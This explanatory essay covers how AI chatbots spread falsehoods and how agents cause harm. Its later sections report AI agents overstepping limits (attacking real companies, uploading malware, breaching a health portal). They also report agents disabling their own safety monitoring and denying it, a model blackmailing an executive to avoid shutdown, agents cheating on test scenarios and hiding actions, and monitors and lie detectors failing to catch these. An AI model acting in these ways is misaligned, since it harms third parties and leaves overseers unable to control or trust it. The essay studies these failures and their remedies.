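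Researchers can avoid some of these disputes by testing for coherence, as Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for belief. If a model ranks one harm above a second and the second above a third, it should rank the first above the third, whether or not people agree with its ranking. Qwen2.5-32B did well on this test, with harms ranging from a ten-minute wait to a hundred deaths. People would agree about most of those comparisons, but they would disagree about where to rank unwanted advice to leave a partner, and a consistent answer from a model wouldn't settle that disagreement.

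## What unrecognised falsehoods do in everyday use

In everyday use, a false answer from a chatbot usually does harm only if someone believes it and acts on it, so the user or an outside source can still stop an error that the model missed. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April to summarise a study of poems people had written about environmental change. Claude replied that the study proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the study didn't look at memory. Illingworth noticed the error as one of the study's two authors, but other readers could not have detected it from the summary alone.

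Claude invented that finding. Other falsehoods start in the user's question, or in a source that the model repeats, and different checks catch them.

### False beliefs in the question

Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?*, written for the consumer organisation Which?, describes a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance. An ISA is a tax-free savings or investment account in the UK, and the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT didn't detect the mistake, and its advice could have led the user to break tax rules.

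Models can also correct a user's false belief when the user has only asked what that belief is. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested whether 24 models could keep track of what a user believes. In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), Zou describes a user who tells ChatGPT that humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what percentage the user believes humans use. The correct answer is 10%, but ChatGPT asks for more context and explains that the idea is a myth.

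Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief if it was false than if it was true, compared with 38.6% for older models. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that…", the newer models' accuracy was only 1.6% lower for false beliefs than for true ones. They could evidently separate belief from fact in those cases, so the problem seems specific to the user's own beliefs. This matters in mental health care, for example, where a doctor may need to acknowledge a patient's false belief to treat the patient.

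In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated one of the tests with ten open models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. A typical prompt was "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?", with the options "Yes", "No" and "Undeterminable". The right answer was always "Yes", whether or not X was true. On average, accuracy was 28 percentage points higher on true claims than on false ones for "believe" and 50 points higher for "vaguely remember", but 14 points lower for "seriously doubt".

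The gap for "vaguely remember" may partly reflect the meaning of "remember". In ordinary English, someone can't remember that X unless X is true, so "No" is a defensible answer when X is false. This can't be the whole explanation, because people can be certain of falsehoods, and the gap for "am certain" was still 49 points.

The negative gap is more revealing. When a claim was true, the models were less likely to confirm that a user doubted it. They often seem to have judged whether the doubt was justified instead of whether the user doubted the claim.

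Nguyen and Salim call this task confusion, meaning that a model checks the claim when the question is about the user. Replies to false claims were right 25.1% of the time when they mainly checked the claim and 75.8% of the time otherwise. To test whether fact-checking caused the errors, the researchers added an instruction that required, permitted or forbade it. The table shows the share of right answers when the claim was false.

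| Expression | No instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking permitted | Fact-checking forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

The models could therefore do the task much better than they did in their ordinary answers. Permitting fact-checking also helped a little, perhaps because any mention of fact-checking made clear that the question was about something else.

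The researchers also tried reducing a model's attention to the claim while it answered. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on users' false beliefs from 59% to 71% and barely reduced its ability to judge the same claims. The other nine models showed smaller, mixed or no effects. None of the ten was a closed frontier model, and the tests covered only single questions, so the problem may be smaller or larger in the chatbots that most people use.

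These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models have no information about truth. If they had none, their answers about what a user believes shouldn't depend so much on whether the belief is true. True claims tend to be more familiar, which could explain part of the pattern, but familiarity wouldn't easily explain why requiring a fact-check made the answers worse.

Forbidding models to fact-check at all would be a bad remedy, because ChatGPT needed to check more to notice the wrong ISA allowance. A good reply to Zou's question would give the user's figure of 10% and add that it is a myth. The three options in Nguyen and Salim's test don't allow this reply, so the scores probably understate how well models could handle false beliefs in conversation. However, ChatGPT did not give this reply in Zou's example, where it was free to do so.

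### Answers that vary from day to day

Even when a question contains no mistake, the answer may depend on when someone asks it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For the project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff checked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance.

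The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and on some of the more sensitive ones, none repeated the main piece of misinformation. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, or the rules in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

A chatbot can be accurate on most days and still be inconsistent over ten weeks. Suppose it is asked the same question once a day and has a 95% chance of answering correctly each time, independent of its other answers. The chance that it is right on all 70 days is 0.95^70, or about 3%. Someone who asks only once has a 5% chance of getting a wrong answer and no way to see that the answers on other days differ.

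If each answer independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, asking three times and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to about 0.7%. But a chatbot that relies on last year's benefit rates may give the same wrong figure every time, which makes the figure look more reliable. Models also tend to repeat false answers based on strong associations, with the same effect.

In a separate test, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims that were circulating online, including claims about wars and the royal family. Several models repeated misinformation both before and after Full Fact published articles about it. Before publication, a chatbot might have found little except the false claim, but one that repeated the claim afterwards either didn't find the correction or gave it too little weight.

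This looks worse than the benchmark result, but the two tests cover different situations. Voter ID has years of reporting and official guidance behind it, whereas more pages may repeat a new hoax than correct it. Full Fact also chose claims that were already misleading people, so its test is weak evidence of how often chatbots are wrong in general. It does suggest that they are least reliable about breaking news and new rumours, when people have few other ways to check.

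### How style affects trust

Communication scientists at Radboud University tested how much style affects whether a false answer convinces users. According to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt system that gave correct answers.

Equal ratings don't prove that users missed the errors. If eloquence adds one point to a rating and errors take one away, the two systems would get the same rating even though users had noticed every error. They would also get the same rating if neither style nor accuracy affected ratings. To tell these cases apart, a study would need to compare an accurate system with an inaccurate one that writes in the same style.

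The result is a problem for developers in either case. If the people who rate answers during post-training respond in the same way, a model can raise its ratings as much by writing better as by being more accurate, so ratings alone would be a poor way to train it to avoid falsehoods.

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested a possible reason for this trust. People tend to be wary of information from machines because they assume machines lack human intuition and judgement. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that this assumption weakened as a chatbot became more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Sundar suggests that a conversational answer seems tailored to the user because it responds to their exact question.

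Warmth has a similar effect. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that warmth increased users' reliance on a chatbot by making them more likely to agree with its incorrect answers. Making chatbots colder might therefore prevent some false beliefs, but it wouldn't help users tell true answers from false ones.

### Errors in medical work

Professionals should be better able to catch errors because they know the subject and have procedures for checking. Medicine has examples of these safeguards both working and failing.

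Some errors enter records that people later treat as evidence. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a paper on how to study AI hallucinations, cites research in which OpenAI's speech-to-text system Whisper made up misleading content in transcripts of medical conversations. A doctor who remembers the appointment might notice an invented sentence, but a colleague who reads the transcript a year later probably won't, unless the clinic has kept the recording.

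Invented references are easier to catch, and they can be rare. The same paper cites a test in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references were invented, a much lower rate than in earlier studies. The test covered scientific topics with a broad, established consensus. The rate may be higher for a rare disease or a new treatment, which appear less often in training data.

Even a rate of 0.6% matters in a long document. If each reference has an independent 0.6% chance of being invented, a review with 50 references has a 1 − 0.994^50, or about 26%, chance of containing at least one invented reference. Looking up every title is a simple way to find them, but it is easy to skip because 49 or 50 of the searches will usually turn up a real paper.

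A model can also cite a real paper but misreport its findings. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee examined almost 5,000 summaries of scientific papers, written by ten leading models. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that the models drew inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases.

Suppose a drug reduced migraines in a trial of 60 adults who had already tried two other treatments. The summary "the drug reduces migraines" extends the finding to children, older patients and people who have never been treated. A doctor who checks that the trial exists will find a real paper about the right drug, but will catch the error only by reading who took part.

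Checking against a source also fails if the source is false. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that Almira Osmanovic Thunström and colleagues wrote fake papers about an invented disease. Chatbots then began to describe the disease as real. The papers contained obvious jokes, such as funding from the "Galactic Triad" and thanks to colleagues at the Starship Enterprise. Some scientists cited them anyway, apparently without reading them.

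In this case, the chatbots may have reported their sources accurately. A signal that tracks what appears in scientific papers would also have classed the disease as real, so it is dangerous in practice to mistake such a signal for one that tracks truth. Reading the papers would have exposed this hoax, but to detect a more careful fake, a doctor would need independent evidence, such as case reports from other hospitals.

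### What search and outside checks repair

Search helps most when a model lacks a fact or has an outdated version, as with the ISA limit. It helps much less when the model misreads the pages it finds or when those pages are wrong.

| Error | What search can do | What opening the source can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outdated figure | Usually fixes it, if the model finds a current page | Exposes it, if the user checks the date |
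| Invented reference | Can show that no such paper exists | Exposes it, because there is nothing to open |
| Exaggerated summary of a real paper | Little, because the model already has the paper | Exposes it, if the user reads the relevant passage |
| Rule from the wrong part of the UK | Helps if the model asks or works out where the user lives | Exposes it, if the page says where the rule applies |
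| Fake paper about a fake disease | May cause the error | Exposes only obvious fakes |

News is a good test of these limits because the answer often depends on recent articles. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found that the assistants routinely misrepresented the news, whatever the language or country. heise online's *AI and Hallucinations* reports a study of the same four products in which about 37% of answers contained errors, down from about half in an earlier study. The cited sources were often invented too. Gemini did surprisingly badly, given that it could search in real time.

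These figures describe products from 2025, and the improvement between the two studies suggests current error rates are lower. The kinds of error will probably change more slowly than the rates. A developer can reduce some of these errors by restricting a chatbot to vetted documents, such as a hospital's own guidelines. This keeps out hoaxes and makes it easier for the chatbot to decline when the documents do not contain an answer. But the chatbot can still misread a guideline, and it will answer fewer questions.

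Citations help only if users open them. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem) cites earlier research in which clicking on sources helped people rely on a chatbot more appropriately, but few people clicked. Yazan and colleagues found that users kept relying on a chatbot's answers when they had fact-checking tools. Whether people checked depended on their own characteristics, and some always did while others never did.

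Suppose that 100 people receive the same false answer and 30 of them check it with a tool that has an 80% chance of exposing the error. Then 24 people discover the error and 76 remain misled. A perfect tool would lower the number misled only to 70, while persuading another 30 people to use the original tool would lower it to 52. When few people check, persuading more people to check therefore helps more than perfecting the tool, but people who never check are hard to persuade.

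Verification tools may also make people more sceptical, as Liao and Sundar found. This is an improvement only if they doubt mainly false answers. A user who doubts every answer equally will reject some truths along with some falsehoods, and will be no better at telling them apart.

Checking an answer with another chatbot is quicker than reading a source. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, but this may be because careful people were more likely both to consult them and to answer correctly. A second model is an imperfect check because models often fail on the same questions. If both have learned the same false association or drawn on the same fake paper, their agreement is very little evidence that the answer is true.

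Companies can check answers before users see them, which protects people who never verify anything. They have a legal reason to do so. When Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about discounted fares for bereaved travellers, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. An airline can compare its chatbot's answers with its own fare rules, but a company that offers a general chatbot has no comparable reference for most of what people ask.

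The harm from the remaining errors depends partly on what people would have used instead. The UK AI Security Institute compared people who researched four political issues with a chatbot and people who used internet search. Both groups came to believe more true information and less false information, to about the same extent. This held even when the researchers told the chatbots to be more persuasive. The experiment covered one country, one election and short sessions, so it can't rule out harm from longer use or on other subjects.

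This is consistent with the high error rates in the news studies, because one mistake can make a whole answer count as wrong. An answer with nine true statements and one false one may still leave a reader better informed. Someone who asks only for the ISA limit doesn't benefit in this way, because the false figure is the whole answer.

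## What follows for agents that act on their own

Someone who gets a false answer from a chatbot can check it before acting on it. An agent acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and may do damage before anyone checks its work. It can do harm because it doesn't recognise the harm, or because it does and goes ahead anyway.

Claude Opus 4.7 once attacked a real company because it wrongly assumed it had permission. Anthropic was running the model in a cybersecurity exercise against a fictional company and had told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The model found a real company with the same name and correctly concluded that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise.

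Other models have recognised a harm and gone ahead. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with a fictional scenario in which a company is about to shut a model down, and the model discovers that the man in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. In a typical example, a model that blackmailed him acknowledged in its reasoning that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", then gave the high stakes as a reason to do it.

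### Why the two failures need different remedies

Suppose that an agent goes ahead with an action whenever

value of the task > w × p × h

where h is the size of the possible harm, p is the agent's estimate of the chance that the action will cause it, and w is the weight that the agent gives to harm. Let the task be worth 10 and the harm be 1,000.

| Agent | w | p | w × p × h | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
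| Unaware | 1 | 0.001 | 1 | Goes ahead |
| Unaware, after learning the facts | 1 | 0.9 | 900 | Stops |
| Indifferent | 0.005 | 0.9 | 4.5 | Goes ahead |
| Indifferent, after training to give harm more weight | 1 | 0.9 | 900 | Stops |

Developers who mistake one failure for the other will choose a remedy that does very little. The unaware agent stops when it is given information, but doubling the weight it gives to harm would raise its total only to 2. Giving harm more weight does stop the indifferent agent, whose total would rise only to 5 even with complete certainty.

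Real agents behave less neatly than this, partly because pressure to complete the task can lower an agent's estimate of p. An agent that would have to stop if its target were real may conclude too easily that the target is fake. New facts then help only if the agent can't explain them away.

### Three of OpenAI's incidents

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

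The breach shows that the agent could get in, but not whether it knew it was trespassing, thought the portal was part of its task, or never considered permission at all. The minor effects don't settle the question either, since an agent that knew it was trespassing might have done little damage if its task required little. Investigators could learn more by rerunning the agent from just before the breach and telling it that the portal was off limits. If it then stayed out, ignorance would be the likelier explanation.

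ABC News reported the second incident in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In two cases, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said that this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

The denial is a lie only if the agent represented it as false and made it to mislead. The agent may instead have lost track of what it did. When an agent's record of its work grows too long, software often replaces the earlier parts with a summary, and an agent whose summary omits a step could sincerely deny having taken it. Such summaries affect what models report. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model had almost stopped acknowledging that its actions might affect real systems, but after a new summary it acknowledged this about 40%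 of the time.

The agent may also have remembered the step but thought it was allowed. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, models that acknowledged a prohibited action often described it as permitted. If the OpenAI agent answered "no" when asked whether it had done anything wrong, it could have been mistaken about the rules. A lie is a better explanation if it denied changing the monitoring while the change was still in its record.

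An agent's attempt to hide an action is stronger evidence of recognition, because it is hard to see why the agent would hide it unless it represented that someone would object. OpenAI reported in August that its agents had broken into the company's own systems during internal tests and in some cases had tried to hide their behaviour, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). But an agent can hide an action without representing it as harmful, just as a student who hides notes during an exam knows the rule but may see nothing bad about breaking it.

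After its agents attacked a German wiki, OpenAI called the attack an instance of misalignment, which Fortune (2026) explains as an AI system's failure to follow human intentions. This label doesn't distinguish ignorance from disregard, because an agent can fail to follow human intentions without understanding what it is doing. OpenAI also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. A useful standard would require companies to publish what the agent wrote before it acted and how it behaved when they reran it with different information.

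### Rerunning an incident with different facts

Anthropic did this for several of its own incidents. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python packages, during an exercise that was supposed to be offline. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies checking new packages, but the model went on to access one company's live database.

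Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic accepted that Claude believed this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic later concluded that it shouldn't have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

To test the explanation, researchers went back to points in the record, edited what the model had just seen and let it continue. They did the same with Opus 4.7.

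| Model | What researchers added | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7 | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack | It attacked much less often |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | It wrote more often that they might be real, but acted at about the same rate |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the target was on the public internet | It abandoned the original upload every time, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do it |
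| Mythos 5 | A reminder to leave other systems alone | It stopped at once in 90% of reruns, or in 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier |

Opus 4.7 behaved much like the unaware agent, since information about permission made a large difference to what it did. Mythos 5 is harder to classify. Just before it committed to the upload, it wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns with signs of reality, compared with about 11% without them. It still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, as before. This looks like disregard, though the model may have mentioned the possibility without taking it seriously. When researchers asked whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged this in only 17% of reruns with signs of reality and 10% without them, a difference that could be noise. The plain statement did stop the original upload, so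 Mythos 5 gave some weight to real harm once it could no longer explain the evidence away.

Anthropic's explanation is that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing. Researchers showed the outputs from the incident one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly called the evidence real only three times, about 1% of the total. The comparison exaggerates the bias, because the fresh copies had to answer a direct question and had not been told that the exercise was offline. Being told that would also change how a person interpreted odd details.

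The change over time is more convincing. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to the upload, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers to follow-up questions. This fell to about 15% over about the next 200 actions, even as evidence grew that the systems were real. It also acknowledged possible harm twice as often when the researchers described the question as a private note (27%, against 13%). When the researchers asked why it was continuing after it had admitted some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

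A single reminder isn't enough to prevent this kind of failure. The reminder about scope lost more than half its effect within three of the model's own turns, and these exercises ran for 10 to 34 hours.

One good outcome isn't strong evidence of restraint either. An internal research model at Anthropic stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it kept going in most reruns. Mythos 5's behaviour also wasn't confined to one badly configured exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs at AISI, which had deliberately left internet access on.

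### What cheating rates reveal about capability and training

Companies publish only the bad cases, so published incidents don't show how often agents misbehave. Gray Swan, a security company, measured the rate by running agents through 25 scenarios and counting how often they cheated. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) found very large differences in that rate.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
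| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra has a low cheating rate, but it should be near the bottom of this table if greater capability made agents cheat more. More capable agents are better at finding shortcuts, so its low rate probably doesn't come from failing to notice them, as it might for a weak model. But capability could also reduce cheating, since an agent that can solve a task honestly has less need for a shortcut.

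Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, so no model could solve it honestly. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Since the newer models couldn't have done better by finding an honest solution, differences in training are the more likely explanation. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their behaviour in a real environment could be better or worse.

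AISI also attributes much of the variation to training. It defines cheating as using a shortcut outside a task's scope or against its rules. All five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time, and how often they tried didn't consistently rise or fall with capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for one of them, GPT-5.4, at 14.1%. That rate isn't comparable with Gray Swan's figures because the tasks were different.

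Even at the lowest rate, an agent would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent runs. That chance would be lower in ordinary work if Gray Swan's scenarios make cheating unusually tempting.

A cheating rate also doesn't show whether the agent knew that it was cheating. When AISI asked models about their attempts, they described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time, and AISI thinks some may have misunderstood the rules. In other cases, a model took an action after considering in its written reasoning whether it would be cheating. Clearer rules might help with misunderstandings but probably not with these cases. Often the models wrote nothing about the decision, so either explanation is possible.

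### Why a lie detector misses sincere errors

Reading an agent's activations might reveal what it left out of its reasoning. Developers could, for example, use a detector that raises an alarm whenever a model writes something that it represents as false. Such a detector would be useful if the OpenAI agent's denial was a lie. But when a model is sincerely wrong, what it writes matches what it represents, so the detector would not raise an alarm. If 20 of an agent's 100 false reports are lies and the other 80 are errors, a perfect lie detector will catch only the 20 lies.

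Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation may have been one of those errors. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, though its tools for interpreting activations gave weak signs that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. If the model did represent its claim about the simulation as true, a perfect detector would have flagged nothing throughout the attack. It would also have flagged nothing from Opus 4.7, which correctly wrote that the company was real and apparently believed its false assumption about permission.

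Monitors that read an agent's written reasoning can have the same problem. When Anthropic tested new monitors on records of its incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Written reasoning may also become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That is a good reason to monitor activations, but better access to a model's beliefs won't reveal that a belief is false.

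Training agents to pass a lie detector could make sincere errors more common, because an agent can pass either by telling the truth or by coming to represent a convenient falsehood internally as true. I don't know of evidence that training has had this effect, but Mythos 5's reasoning shows how easily a model can hold on to a convenient conclusion despite contrary evidence.

Detectors also miss some lies, as truth probes missed sycophantic ones. To catch sincere errors, a monitor needs information from outside the agent, such as a list of the systems the agent is allowed to access. It can then block an action regardless of what the agent believes. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, and that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented those incidents.

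### Teaching reasons and teaching cases

Outside controls limit what an agent can do, but developers also want agents that would avoid doing harm without those controls. Kutasov and colleagues compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, to do this. In their tests, they gave the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

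The researchers tried the obvious remedy, which was to train the model on similar cases in which an assistant behaves well. They also tried training it on cases in which the assistant explains its ethical reasons, and on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice.

| Training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar cases, good behaviour only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
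| Similar cases, with reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More similar cases, with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on conversations in which the model advised a user, but never had to act itself, worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about cases similar to the test. It also led to better results on a separate automated audit of misbehaviour. Training on cases similar to the test can therefore be risky, because it raises the test score while making the test less useful for finding problems that remain elsewhere.

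The comparison supports teaching reasons more strongly than it supports teaching through advice. Claude had rewritten each answer in the advice set to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training, so advice without carefully written reasons had almost no effect. The reasons also accounted for most of the improvement in the similar cases.

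Training on documents about the constitution together with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, so this improvement also carried over to a new situation.

Lindsey is more pessimistic about alignment training in general, writing that it often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training carries over much better than other training. They also found signs of narrow generalisation, since Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude.

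Anthropic's incidents support Lindsey's caution. According to Kutasov and colleagues, the company has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 came later, and both attacked real systems. This may be partly because the training mainly addressed disregard. A model that blackmails someone usually has the relevant facts but gives them too little weight. Opus 4.7 needed to check whether it had permission, and good reasons for respecting other people's property don't help a model that assumes the owner has consented.

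Training may still teach an agent to check such assumptions. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test that the exercises didn't cover. A more direct experiment would train one copy of a model on ethical advice and another on deciding whether a target is real and whether anyone has authorised an attack. Both copies would then face unfamiliar exercises with misleading instructions. If only the second copy stopped to check, developers would need to teach agents to investigate the facts as well as to care about them.
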